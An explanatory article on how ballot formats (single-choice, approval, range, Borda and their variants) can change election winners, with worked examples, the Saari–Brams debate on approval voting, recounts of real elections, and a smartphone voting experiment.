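# How ballot format changes election outcomes: single-choice, approval, range and Borda ballots compared

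## The four ballot formats and how they are compared

Social choice theory, a field between economics, political science and philosophy, studies how a group can record its members' opinions and combine them to choose one option from several. It took shape in eighteenth-century France, where the mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about who should win when no candidate has the support of more than half the voters. Scholars still disagree about how to choose among three or more options. When there are only two, almost everyone accepts that the one with more votes should win.

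A village could use an empty plot of land for a library, a park or a car park. On a single-choice ballot, each villager marks one option. On an approval ballot, they tick every option they would accept. On a range ballot, they score each option from 0 to 4, and on a Borda ballot, they rank the three from best to worst. The four ballots can produce different winners even if the villagers' opinions stay the same.

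### Ballot format and counting rule

The ballot format, which some authors call the "input method" or "input rule", is what the voter has to mark. The counting rule, or aggregation rule, is how officials combine the marks on all the ballots into a result. The everyday term "voting system" covers both, which is a problem mainly when explaining why two systems produced different results.

Officials can count the same ballots in different ways. With rankings, they can give points for each place and add them up, or they can run an instant run-off, in which they eliminate the option with the fewest first places and repeat until one option is first on more than half the ballots. With scores, they can compare averages or medians, which may produce different winners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, five voters score three candidates from 0 to 4, and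 one candidate has the highest average score while another has the highest median. Each format has a customary counting rule, so a comparison of "approval voting" with "the Borda count" normally changes both the format and the rule.

### What the voter marks and how officials count it

On a **single-choice ballot**, the voter marks one option, and the option with the most votes wins. This format is the most widely used and the easiest to explain, but it doesn't record the voter's opinion of the other options, including which ones they strongly oppose.

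On an **approval ballot**, the voter marks every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. The voter must decide which options are acceptable, and their ranking alone does not determine this. Someone who prefers the library to the park and the park to the car park could honestly mark only the library, or both the library and the park.

On a **range ballot**, voters score each option on a fixed scale, and the option with the highest total wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses the highest average instead, which gives the same winner if every voter scores every option. If some voters leave blanks, the winners can differ, because a blank adds nothing to a total but officials may leave it out of an average. Rescaling the scores, for example from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 25, 50, 75, 100, doesn't change the winner as long as the voters' marks stay in the same places.

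For a **Borda count**, the voter ranks the options. With *m* options, the one in place *i* earns *m* − *i* points, from *m* − 1 for first place down to 0 for last. This is the number of options the voter ranked below it, so an option's Borda total is the number of votes it would collect in two-way votes against each of the other options. Some papers, including *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025), use points from *m* down to 1 instead. This gives every option one extra point per voter and doesn't change the result, provided that every voter ranks every option.

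The smartphone studies of ballot formats used two variants of them. A **combined approval ballot** asks the voter to approve, stay neutral on or disapprove of each option, and officials count these marks as +1, 0 and −1. The arithmetic is the same as for a range ballot with three scores, but the choices are labelled with words. The ballot distinguishes options the voter detests from options the voter has no view about, both of which may be left unticked on an ordinary approval ballot.

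Under the **modified Borda count**, a voter who ranks only *k* options gives them *k*, *k* − 1 and so on down to 1 point, and the rest get nothing. If a villager ranks the library first and leaves the park and the car park blank, the library gets 1 point and leads the others by 1. If the library got the full 2 points for a first place, it would lead by 2, and leaving options blank would increase the villager's influence. A compromise is to split the leftover points between the unranked options, so that the park and the car park get half a point each and the library leads by 1.5. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations* uses averaged points like these for partial ballots in its new variants. Leaving only the last place blank doesn't reduce the voter's influence under the modified count, because 2, 1, 0 has the same gaps as 3, 2, 1.

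Here is how one villager might fill in all six. This villager wants the library most, likes the park nearly as much, and would hate the car park.

| Ballot | The villager's marks | Library | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-choice | Cross beside the library | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | Ticks beside the library and the park | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined approval | Approve, approve, disapprove | +1 | +1 | −1 |
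| Range (0 to 4) | Scores of 4, 3 and 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Borda | First, second, third | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Modified Borda | First, second, blank | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All six ballots are honest reports of the same opinion, but they put different gaps between the library and the park. As a share of the largest gap each ballot allows, the gap is 100% on the single-choice ballot, 0% on both approval ballots, 25% on the range ballot and 50% on both Borda ballots.

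### Names that clash

The word "majority" causes the most confusion. *VoteLab* (Kunz, Banaie and colleagues, 2023), a paper about the smartphone platform behind those studies, calls the single-choice ballot "majority voting". Most other work calls it plurality voting, which is more accurate. If 100 villagers split 40, 35 and 25, the option with 40 has a plurality, meaning more votes than any other, but a strict majority would take more than 50. "First past the post" is another name for the same method, and Brams and Fishburn (2002) describe it as "check-one" voting.

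Range voting, score voting and evaluative voting are also three names for one format. Kunz and colleagues use "score voting", while "evaluative voting" is common in research on French elections, where the scale is often short and may include a negative grade. An evaluative ballot with the grades −1, 0 and +1 is therefore the same as a combined approval ballot.

### Profiles, Condorcet winners and honest ballots

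A preference profile lists every voter's ranking (or scores) of the options. Because the four counts above treat all voters alike, it is enough to know how many people hold each ranking. Three options allow six rankings without ties, so six numbers describe the village's profile. Strictly, the profile of what people think is separate from the ballots they hand in. Researchers see the ballots but usually have to infer the opinions.

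A profile of rankings determines the result of every two-way contest. The library beats the park if more villagers rank it above the park than below. A Condorcet winner beats every other option in these contests, and a Condorcet loser loses to every other option. A profile may lack either one. Suppose one voter ranks the options library, park, car park; another ranks them park, car park, library; and a third ranks them car park, library, park. The library then beats the park, the park beats the car park, and the car park beats the library, each by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner or loser.

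Researchers often compare ballots by whether they elect the Condorcet winner, but that standard is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Brams and Mathias Risse defend electing the Condorcet winner, while Donald Saari and Michael Dummett defend electing the Borda winner. The two can differ because the Borda winner may lose one head-to-head contest narrowly and win the others by wide margins. Single-choice ballots do not contain enough information to identify a Condorcet winner, so checking whether they elected one requires voters' rankings from another source.

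Ballot formats are more likely to give different results for a polarising option, meaning one that many voters strongly like and many strongly dislike. This is because a single-choice ballot does not record the dislike.

A sincere vote reports the voter's real preferences. A strategic vote departs from them, or picks among several sincere ballots, to get a better result given how the voter expects others to vote. Approval voting can offer several sincere ballots. A voter never has a reason to approve an option while leaving out one they like better, according to *Approval voting*, an entry in Electowiki, a wiki on election methods, so an approval ballot is sincere if it has no such gap. The villager in the table has two useful sincere ballots, the library alone or the library and the park. (Approving all three is also sincere, but it helps no option against another.) If the villager drops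 the park because it looks like the library's main rival, the choice is strategic even though the ballot is still sincere. Sincere and strategic range ballots can also be hard to tell apart, because only the voter knows whether a 3 or a 2 reflects their real view of the park.

Outcome consistency is how far different ballot formats give the same winner or the same order of options. Kunz and colleagues measure it for each place in the order, so a value of 1 for first place means that all their formats put the same option first, and 0.5 means that two out of four did. Voter consistency is how far one person's marks on different ballots agree. A villager who crosses the library on one ballot but ranks the park first on another is inconsistent, unless strategy explains the difference. A mismarked ballot, such as a ranking with a clear first place and two options tied for second, breaks an instruction,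 but officials can still count part of it. They cannot count any part of a void ballot, such as a single-choice ballot with two crosses, though two crosses are valid on an approval ballot.

### Counting effect and behavioural effect

Suppose the village votes once with crosses and once with rankings, and the library wins the first vote while the park wins the second. The villagers may have honestly reported the same opinions both times, so that only the method of counting changed the result. Or some villagers who liked the park best may have crossed the library because they feared the car park would win, then put the park first on the ranked ballot. The part of a changed result that comes from the count alone is the counting effect, and the part that comes from people marking their ballots differently is the behavioural effect.

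The distinction is an old one. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger wrote in 1951 about a "mechanical" effect, by which an electoral law turns votes into parliamentary seats, and a "psychological" effect, by which voters and parties foresee the mechanical one and adapt to it. Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues (2012), in *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections*, carried the idea over to elections with a single winner. They compared plurality voting with a majority run-off, in which the top two candidates meet in a second round if nobody has more than half the votes in the first. Write O(rule, votes) for the chance that the Condorcet winner wins when officials apply a given rule to a given set of votes. Then, for a move from plurality to a run-off:

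- total effect = O(run-off, run-off votes) − O(plurality, plurality votes)
- counting effect = O(run-off, plurality votes) − O(plurality, plurality votes)
- behavioural effect = O(run-off, run-off votes) − O(run-off, plurality votes)

The counting and behavioural effects add up to the total effect because the term O(run-off, plurality votes) appears once with each sign and cancels. This term is the hypothetical outcome of applying run-off rules to the votes people cast under plurality. The two effects can have opposite signs, so two large changes may add up to a small total.

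The calculation is easy here because both systems start with a single choice from each voter and the researchers knew who would win any second round. It is harder when the ballot formats differ. A Borda count needs rankings, so researchers can't run one on single-choice ballots. They can treat the first places on ranked ballots as single-choice votes, but then they are measuring the counting effect on votes people cast by ranking, and the split between the two effects may come out differently. Neither set of votes is a neutral starting point, so it matters which one a study used.

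The behavioural effect is broader than Duverger's psychological effect in that voters may mark a ballot differently for reasons unrelated to the result, such as misreading the instructions or feeling uneasy about giving a negative grade. But most experiments capture less than Duverger had in mind. Fiva and Folke (2016), who studied a change in the seat formula for Norwegian municipal elections, include the reactions of all political agents, parties as well as voters, among the psychological effects. Studies of ballot formats nearly always fix the list of options in advance, so they miss candidates who would stand only under approval voting.

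### Five designs for telling the effects apart

*Voting Experiments*, edited by Blais, Laslier and Van der Straeten, brings together laboratory, survey and field experiments. For comparing ballot formats, it is more useful to sort the studies by who fills in which ballot and where the preferences come from.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
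| Recounting one set of rankings | Apply several counting rules to the same ballots | The counting effect, with behaviour held fixed | How the same voters would have marked a different ballot |
| Same people, several ballots | Put the same question to each participant in every format | Outcome consistency and voter consistency, without differences between groups | What participants would have marked if they had not just filled in the other ballots |
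| Random assignment to one ballot | Draw lots to decide which format each participant sees | The total effect of the format, free of influence from earlier ballots | Any one voter's consistency, or (without further data) the split between counting and behaviour |
| Laboratory elections | Assign preferences to participants and pay them according to who wins | Strategic voting, and both effects separately, because researchers know every voter's true ranking | How people vote on opinions and loyalties of their own |
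| Surveys beside real elections | Ask voters on or around election day to fill in other ballots as well | How a real electorate marks other formats when it knows the candidates | What the same voters would do if the other ballot decided the election, and what those who refuse would have marked |

A recount is the cheapest design and shows the effect of the counting rule most clearly. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations* applies several versions of the Borda count to real ranked ballots. The weakness of a recount is that it assumes, and cannot test, that voters who ranked candidates under one counting rule would have submitted the same rankings under another. Rankings also do not contain approvals or scores, so a researcher who wants to recount them as approval ballots has to invent a cut-off, such as each voter's top two candidates, and the winner may depend on that choice.

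When the same people fill in several ballots, as the 120 participants did in the smartphone experiment that Kunz and colleagues describe, researchers don't have to guess how each person would have voted in the other formats. The design also produces more data, with 120 ballots in each of the four formats instead of the 30 there would be if each person were randomly assigned one format. However, the ballots are not independent. Someone who has just voted for a library on the single-choice ballot may score it highest on the range ballot to look consistent, or may have thought harder about another option, such as a park, by the fourth ballot. Researchers can shuffle the order of the ballots, which spreads such influences evenly over the formats but does not remove them.

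Random assignment removes them but requires many more participants. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) tested 24 configurations of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The experiment recruited roughly 75 participants for each configuration, which makes about 1,800 places to fill. Even with groups of that size, if half of a large population favours an option, the share in a random group will typically differ from half by about 6 percentage points. Two groups using identical ballots could therefore easily elect different winners in a close race, so a different winner in one group is weak evidence by itself. Differences in average marks, or in the number of options people approve, are much easier to measure reliably.

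In laboratory elections, unlike in the other kinds of comparison, researchers know what voters want. Van der Straeten and colleagues ran 23 sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal, most of them with 21 participants. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20, and each participant drew a position on the same line. Each session held eight elections, one of which was chosen at random to determine the payment. Participants received 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus the distance between their position and the winner's, so someone at position 11 would receive 19 if the candidate at 10 won and 10 if the candidate at 1 won. Because participants were spread evenly along the line, the candidate at 10 was the Condorcet winner. The researchers could identify strategic votes by comparing each ballot with the voter's position. Participants also voted four times in a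 row under the same rule, with the scores announced each time, which gave them a chance to learn.

These experimental elections leave out most other aspects of politics. The candidates are only positions on a scale, so participants have no long-standing admiration for them and would feel no shame at being seen voting for them. A participant who abandons a distant candidate for a few euros may be slower to abandon a party in a real election.

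Surveys run alongside real elections involve voters who have attachments to the parties. In an exit poll, researchers stop voters outside the polling station, ask how they just voted, and have them rank, approve or score the same parties on paper. If someone's top-ranked party differs from the party they say they voted for, they may have voted strategically. They may also have misremembered their vote or be unwilling to admit to an unpopular choice.

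Willingness to answer also varies with political leaning. Researchers usually correct for this by giving each respondent a weight equal to their party's official vote share divided by its share of the sample. If a party won 20 per cent at the polling station but its voters make up only 16 per cent of the sample, each of them counts 1.25 times. These weights correct only the party shares. If the supporters who answer have milder views than those who don't, their approvals and scores will be milder than those of the party's voters as a whole, and the weights will magnify the error.

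## Why the same preferences can produce different winners

Suppose the 100 villagers now choose among three options, A, B and C. Forty of them rank A first, B second and C third. Another 35 rank C first, then B, then A, and the remaining 25 rank B first, then C, then A. The villagers vote honestly, and their rankings do not change with the ballot format.

In a two-way vote, B beats A by 60 to 40, since only the A-first voters prefer A. B also beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. So B is the Condorcet winner and A is the Condorcet loser. A still wins on the single-choice ballot, with C second and B last, the reverse of the order in the two-way votes.

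| Ballot | What the voters mark | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-choice | Their first choice | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Borda | Full rankings | 80 | 125 | 95 | B |
| Approval | Everyone approves one option | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Approval | The B-first voters also approve C | 40 | 25 | 60 | C |
| Approval | The A-first voters also approve B | 40 | 65 | 35 | B |
| Range (0 to 4) | The A-first voters give B a 1 | 160 | 175 | 190 | C |
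| Range (0 to 4) | The A-first voters give B a 2 | 160 | 215 | 190 | B |
| Modified Borda | Full rankings | 180 | 225 | 195 | B |
| Modified Borda | The A-first voters rank only A | 100 | 145 | 155 | C |

In both range rows, every voter gives 4 to their favourite and 0 to the option they like least. The C-first voters give B a 1, and the B-first voters give C a 2. The two rows differ only in the score that the A-first voters give B.

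### What each ballot leaves out

A single-choice ballot records only a voter's first choice, so any village with 40 first places for A, 35 for C and 25 for B gets the same result. In the table, A is the Condorcet loser. If the C-first and B-first voters had all ranked A second instead of last, A would have beaten B by 75 to 25 and C by 65 to 35, making A the Condorcet winner, but the single-choice ballots would have been identical.

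A ranking shows the order of a voter's preferences but not how strong they are. The 40 A-first voters would submit the same ranking whether they thought B nearly as good as A or only slightly better than C. Range ballots record that difference, and here it decides the winner. C leads B by only 15 points in the first range row, so B wins if at least 16 of the 40 raise their score for B from 1 to 2.

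Range voting has a different weakness. Adding up scores treats one voter's 2 as worth the same as another's, but two people with the same lukewarm opinion of B may write 1 and 2. The length of the scale can also change the winner. If every voter gives their favourite the top score, their last choice 0 and the other candidate something in between, A can't win on a scale from 0 to 4, because A gets exactly 160 and C gets at least 165. On a scale from 0 to 10, A can win with 400 to C's 375 and B's 325, if everyone gives their second choice a 1.

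An approval ballot divides the options into two groups and doesn't record how a voter ranks the options within each group. When the B-first voters tick both B and C, the two ticks count equally, so C can beat B by 60 to 25 in a village where 65 people prefer B to C.

Combined approval ballots add a neutral mark between approval and disapproval, which helps if voters use it. If everyone approves their first choice, stays neutral on their second and disapproves of their third, the totals are 25 for B, −5 for C and −20 for A, with the same order and gaps as under Borda. If the 75 people who rank B second disapprove of it instead, B falls to −50 and C wins.

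Modified Borda ballots let voters rank as many or as few candidates as they like. In the last row of the table, the 40 A-first voters who rank only A get their worst result, because each of them gives A only 1 point. If their ballots gave A the full 3 points and the unranked candidates nothing, A would win with 180 points to 155 for C and 145 for B. If the remaining 3 points on each of these ballots were split equally between B and C, C would win with 215 points to 205 for B and 180 for A.

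### Split votes and second choices

A wins the single-choice vote because the 60 voters who rank A last split their votes between B and C. If either B or C withdrew, the other would beat A by 60 to 40. Saari (2008) recounts in *Mathematics and Voting* that Borda complained about this in 1770, blaming single-choice voting for the French Academy's choice of new members. Similarly, James Buckley, a Conservative, won the 1970 Senate election in New York with 39 per cent of the vote against two liberal opponents. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) use this election as their example of a split vote.

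Approval voting can overcome the vote split, but only if enough voters tick a second candidate. A stays at 40 ticks because nobody ranks A second. C overtakes A if at least six of the B-first voters also tick C, and B overtakes A if at least 16 of the 75 voters who rank it second also tick it.

Borda mends it by giving points for second places automatically. To see how much a second place has to be worth, let a first place earn 1 point, a second place *s* points and a third place nothing:

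- A gets 40
- B gets 25 + 75*s*
- C gets 35 + 25*s*

When *s* is 0, this is the single-choice count. When *s* is 0.5, it is the Borda count with all totals halved. A wins only if a second place is worth less than a fifth of a first place. At *s* = 0.2 all three options tie on 40, and for any larger value B wins.

Borda and range voting therefore tend to favour options that many voters find acceptable, even if few like them best. *Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022) gives an extreme case in which 100 voters rank five actors and all put Smith second. Smith would beat any of the others head to head by at least 60 to 40. But he gets no votes on a single-choice ballot, and an instant run-off eliminates him first. Under Borda he wins with 300 points to the runner-up's 220.

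Under the Borda count, an option that most voters rank first can lose. Suppose 51 voters rank A>B>C and 49 rank B>C>A. B wins by 149 points to 102, because the A-first voters rank B second while the B-first voters rank A last. If C withdrew, A would win by 51 to 49. The Borda winner can therefore also depend on whether a losing option stands.

Range voting doesn't always favour the widely acceptable option either. In slides from a talk, Brams (2009) gives an example with five voters. One scores A at 6 and B at 1, while the other four score A at 1 and B at 2. A wins by 10 points to 9, though four of the five voters prefer B. Under approval voting, if each voter approved only their favourite, B would win by 4 to 1. With range ballots, one voter who has strong feelings, or who uses more of the scale, can outweigh several with mild preferences.

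### Why rankings don't determine an approval result

Let *x* be the number of A-first voters who also approve B, *y* the number of C-first voters who also approve B, and *z* the number of B-first voters who also approve C. The approval totals are then:

- A: 40
- B: 25 + *x* + *y*
- C: 35 + *z*

All of these ballots are sincere. Since *x* + *y* can range from 0 to 75 and *z* from 0 to 25, the village can produce all 13 possible orders of the three options, counting ties.

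*Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (Brams and Sanver, 2005) gives a simple test for whether an option can win on sincere approval ballots. Each voter who ranks the option last approves only their own favourite, and everyone else approves it along with everything they like better. If the option doesn't win on those ballots, it can't win on any sincere ballots. For C, the test gives the result in the table, where C wins with 60 votes to A's 40 and B's 25. B can win with 100 votes, and A can win with 40. If six of the A-first voters moved away, the test would rule A out, because A would have at most 34 votes and C would have at least the 35 of its own supporters.

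Brams and Sanver also proved that a Condorcet winner always passes the test. So does any option that would win an instant run-off, or a count that gives fixed points for each place in a ranking, such as a single-choice vote or a Borda count. A Condorcet loser can also pass, as A does here.

But the three possible winners are not equally likely. If the same share of each group approves a second option, that share replaces *s* in the formula, so B wins whenever it is above a fifth. A wins outright only if fewer than 15 of the 75 voters who rank B second approve it and fewer than 5 of the 25 B-first voters approve C. For C to win, the B-first voters must be more willing than the others to approve a second option. Even if all 25 of them approve C, it loses to B once more than 35 of the other 75 approve B.

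### The charge of indeterminacy, and the reply

Saari and Van Newenhizen, mathematicians at Northwestern University, argued against approval voting using a village much like this one. Six of their 15 voters rank A>C>B, five rank B>C>A and four rank C>B>A, the same pattern with B and C swapped. Because approval voting could put the three candidates in any order, they called its outcome indeterminate. They had expected approval voting to improve on most other systems, but came to argue that this flaw was bad enough to disqualify it as a reform.

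Their theorem covers "multiple voting systems", in which voters choose among two or more ways of having their ranking counted. Approval voting is one, because each voter decides whether to give one point to their top option, their top two, and so on. Range voting is another, as is a Borda count that accepts ballots ranking only some of the candidates. For every such system with three or more candidates, there is some set of rankings that can produce every possible strict order of the candidates, depending only on how voters choose to have their ballots counted.

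The proof starts from a tie. If equal numbers of voters hold each possible ranking, and the voters with each ranking choose among the ways of counting in the same proportions, every candidate gets the same total. A few voters can then produce any order by choosing differently. In the 40/35/25 village, every option gets 40 votes when 15 of the 75 voters who rank B second approve it and 5 of the 25 B-first voters also approve C. Changes by at most three voters can then produce any of the 13 orders.

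Saari and Van Newenhizen showed that the problem persists when the electorate changes slightly, so it isn't limited to exact ties. They also found it in electorates whose members largely agree. Suppose 40 voters rank A first, with half ranking B second and half ranking C second. Another 30 rank B first and 30 rank C first, and 20 voters in each of these two groups rank A second. A wins the single-choice vote by 40 to 30 to 30 and beats each rival head to head by 60 to 40. But if everyone who ranks C second also approves C, and all other voters approve only their first choice, C wins the approval vote with 60 to A's 40.

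Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied to Saari and Van Newenhizen in the same issue of *Public Choice* with *The responsiveness of approval voting*. They accepted that one set of rankings could lead to many outcomes, and called this a virtue. They argued that how strongly voters feel about the candidates affects where they stop approving, so approval voting responds to information that rankings leave out. It also gives voters less reason to misrepresent their preferences. They added, citing data from a then-recent election, that the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured, is highly vulnerable to manipulation.

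In a rejoinder, Saari and Van Newenhizen argued that the reply had listed approval voting's merits without weighing them against its drawbacks. They also strengthened their claim, saying that the region of indeterminacy "includes most profiles" and that a small maverick group could determine the result.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree on whether an election should count a voter's approval line, the point in the ranking where approval stops, as an opinion in itself. Suppose two villages have identical rankings, but the B-first voters would be content with C in one village and can hardly bear it in the other. A count that uses only rankings has to elect the same option in both. Brams and Sanver think this is a mistake, because the villages want different things. They think voters' judgements of which options are acceptable should take precedence over the usual criteria,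 such as electing the Condorcet or Borda winner.

This defence depends on the line being reasonably firm. If the same villager would tick one option on Monday and two on Tuesday without a change of mind, the result would differ for no good reason. Saari compares approval voting to an exam in which students decide how to grade their own answers. The comparison shows that two voters with the same opinions can affect the result differently, though it is a little unfair, because exam questions have right answers and only voters can say what they find acceptable. The theorems show which results are possible, not how voters choose, so they can't settle how firm the line is in practice.

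### How far counts of the same rankings can disagree

The winner also depends on how the rankings are counted. From the village's full rankings, a single-choice count elects A, a Borda count elects B and an instant run-off elects C. In the run-off, B is eliminated because it has the fewest first places, and its 25 voters move to C, which then beats A by 60 to 40.

Saari studied positional counts, which give fixed points for each place in a voter's ranking. They include the single-choice count, the Borda count and "vote for two". In one of his examples, an 11-member university department chooses its next chair. Three members rank A>B>C, two A>C>B, two B>C>A and four C>B>A. A wins if each member votes for one candidate, B wins if each votes for two, and C wins under Borda.

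Saari worked out that, with *n* options, changing the points in a positional count can produce up to (*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)! different orders without ties from a single set of rankings, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. That is 4 orders for three options, 18 for four, more than three million for ten, and 439,084,800 for the 12 candidates in the 2016 Republican presidential primaries. With four or more options, some sets of rankings allow every option to finish in every place, depending on the points. The 40/35/25 village is a mild case, with one order when a second place is worth less than a fifth of a first place, the reverse order when it is worth more, and a three-way tie when it is worth exactly a fifth.

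Saari and Tataru, in a 1999 paper that Saari summarises, estimated how often the points given to each rank matter in close elections with three candidates and many voters. They found a probability of 0.31 that every positional count gives the same order, 0.44 that the counts give three different orders, 0.19 that they give five and 0.06 that they give seven. So the choice of points affects the order in 69 per cent of these contests. That figure counts any change in the order, including a tie or a swap between second and third place, and it assumes that voters are, on average, spread evenly over all six rankings, so it should not be read as the chance that a real election would have had a different winner.

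Saari also explained where the disagreements come from. A voter who ranks A>B>C and one who ranks C>B>A cancel out in a two-way vote between any two options. They also cancel out under Borda, since together they give each option 2 points. On single-choice ballots, however, they give one vote to A, one to C and none to B. The village contains 35 such pairs. Without them, 5 voters rank A>B>C and 25 rank B>C>A, and B is plainly ahead. Adding the pairs back doesn't change B's lead under Borda or in the two-way votes, but it gives A and C 35 more single-choice votes each, which moves B from first place to last on those ballots.

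With three options, all the differences among positional counts come from pairs of voters with opposite rankings, and the Borda count is the only positional count these pairs don't affect. It is also the only one that never ranks a Condorcet loser first or a Condorcet winner last. Saari therefore considers it the most reliable positional count.

The Borda count can still disagree with the two-way votes, as in the example with 51 and 49 voters. Saari traces such differences to trios of voters who rank the options in a circle: A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Such a trio gives every option the same number of points under a positional count, but it shifts the two-way votes. Saari thinks it should count as a tie. Someone who believes an option should win if it wins all its two-way votes, whatever the margins, will not accept that.

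### How often recounts of real ballots disagree

Several groups of researchers have applied different counting methods to rankings and scores from real voters, and most found more agreement than the theory might suggest. Regenwetter and colleagues (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, compared the Condorcet, Borda and plurality results of four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates, and found close agreement. They considered the rankings likely to be sincere, which matters because a recount of strategic rankings would show little about what voters wanted.

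In *An empirical evaluation of six voting procedures*, Felsenthal and colleagues (1993) used seven criteria to compare voting procedures across 37 elections in British trade unions, professional associations and non-profit organisations. The procedures were two versions of plurality voting, approval voting, the Borda count and two procedures based on transferring votes. One version of plurality performed worse than the rest, and they found no significant difference among the other five. With only 37 elections, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

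Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, used an online survey about the 2015 election to the parliament of Styria, an Austrian state. Their method, a nonparametric bootstrap, treats the respondents as a stand-in for the electorate. They repeatedly drew random samples of respondents, in which the same person could appear more than once, and applied every counting rule to each sample. This shows how often the rules agree and how much the results depend on who happened to answer the survey.

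The rules, which included several forms of evaluative voting, largely agreed, and circular majorities mattered little. Darmann and colleagues took this as support for the economist Gordon Tullock's claim that many of the problems in voting theory do not appear in practice. However, a bootstrap can't correct for a survey with an unrepresentative sample. Darmann and Klamler (2023), who analysed the 2019 election in the same state, found that the choice of rule did affect the outcome.

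The gap between Saari's 69 per cent and these results comes partly from his assumption that all rankings are equally common. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that models of this kind are widely thought to be highly unrealistic. If one option has a clear lead, most counts will choose it. The gap also comes partly from what the researchers compare, since counts that agree on the winner may still rank the other options differently.

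Sana and colleagues recounted 1,070 Scottish local elections, in which voters rank the candidates. They used the Borda count, "vote for three", "vote for two", plurality and the single transferable vote, which is the system Scotland uses to fill several seats at once. They show the full results for one ward, Renfrewshire Ward 2 in 2022:

| Place | Borda and vote for two | Vote for three | Plurality and single transferable vote |
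|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | McEwan (SNP) | McEwan (SNP) | McEwan (SNP) |
| 2 | Paterson (SNP) | Hughes (Labour) | Grady (Labour) |
| 3 | Grady (Labour) | Paterson (SNP) | Paterson (SNP) |
| 4 | Hughes (Labour) | Grady (Labour) | Nelson (Conservative) |
| 5 | Nelson (Conservative) | Nelson (Conservative) | Hughes (Labour) |

All five counts put Cathy McEwan first, and she was also the Condorcet winner, but the order below her changes with the count. Kate Hughes is second if voters' top three places count equally and last if only first places count. This is probably because Labour had two candidates and Edward Grady took most of the party's first places.

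This would make no difference if the ward had a single seat, but most of the elections in the Scottish data fill three or four seats from six to nine candidates, so the order of the middle places decides who gets in. If the top three in each column won seats, "vote for three" would have seated Hughes, while the other four counts would have seated Grady. The middle places also matter when a village has the money for several projects.

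Sana and colleagues also scored each count from 0 to 1 on two measures. For the first, they removed one candidate at a time, recounted, and measured how much the order of the others changed. In Renfrewshire, Borda and "vote for two" both scored 0.93, plurality 0.80 and the single transferable vote 0.73.

For the second measure, Sana and colleagues looked for the pair of candidates whose final order had the least support among voters. A count scores 1 if at least half of the voters agree with its order for every pair. Otherwise, its score is the share who agree with the worst-supported order divided by the share who disagree. Borda scored 1 and plurality 0.44, so only about 31 per cent of voters agreed with plurality's order for some pair. Across the whole dataset, Borda had the highest score on both measures more often than any other count. Saari's theory would lead us to expect this on the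 second measure, since a Borda total adds up a candidate's votes in all the two-way contests. The result is weaker evidence about winners, because Sana and colleagues scored the whole order and did not count how often first place changed.

Short ballots also complicate the Scottish data. Voters there often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and Sana and colleagues gave unranked candidates no points while keeping the full value of a first place. Under this rule, the A-first voters in the 40/35/25 village get A elected by leaving the other two options blank, but under the modified Borda count the same blanks elect C. The result of recounting ballots with many blanks therefore depends on how the blanks are scored as well as on the choice of count.

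These comparisons hold the voters' marks fixed, so they measure only the effect of how the votes are counted. If the villagers voted on single-choice ballots, some of the B-first voters might mark C to keep A out. C would then win, even though A wins when their rankings are recounted.

The missing behaviour matters most for approval voting. In the village, a "vote for two" recount always elects B with 100 votes, but real approval ballots could also elect A or C.

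## One group voting four ways on the same questions by smartphone

*How voting rules impact legitimacy* (Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 120 people in July 2021. It recorded how people voted on each ballot format, which recounts leave out. Participants answered four questions about COVID-19, each with five options, on single-choice, combined approval, range and modified Borda ballots. They also chose a colour in the same four ways. The option with the highest total always won, so the ballot format changed but the counting method did not. The winner changed with the ballot on the colour question and on three of the four COVID-19 questions.

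The team mainly wanted to know which ballots people regard as legitimate. The plan registered before the experiment, *The Impact of Consensus-Orientation on Legitimacy Ratings* (Hausladen, 2021), lists participants' legitimacy ratings as the only main outcome. The findings about winners and consistency are therefore exploratory, since the team had not committed in advance to any test of them.

### What ran in the app and what ran in the survey

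The app was VoteLab, then called VoteApp, which runs on Android phones. Kunz and colleagues built it so that researchers can set up a voting campaign without programming. On a web page, the researcher writes a question, picks one of seven ballot types and previews the ballot on different phones. To send different ballots to different groups, the researcher gives each question tags, such as a city district, and voters see the questions whose tags they subscribe to. A server adds up the marks when voting closes.

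VoteLab can also record when voters first choose, how long they take and whether they change their minds. Kunz and colleagues suggest that a long decision time indicates a hard choice and that a changed mark indicates a weak preference. Hausladen and colleagues analysed the times, but neither team reports how often participants changed their marks.

Only the COVID-19 votes ran in the app. The survey screens appear in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2023), *Preferential voting prevails as most legitimate in polarized decision-making contexts*. Participants started in Qualtrics, an online survey service, then installed the app, subscribed to the tag "Experiment" and checked that they could see all 16 COVID-19 votes. Still in the survey, they imagined choosing a colour they would all see every day. They voted on yellow, black, green,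 blue and red in each format, partly as practice, and rated the four ballots. They then read the COVID-19 questions, filled in the 16 ballots in the app, and returned to Qualtrics to rate the ballots again and answer questions about themselves.

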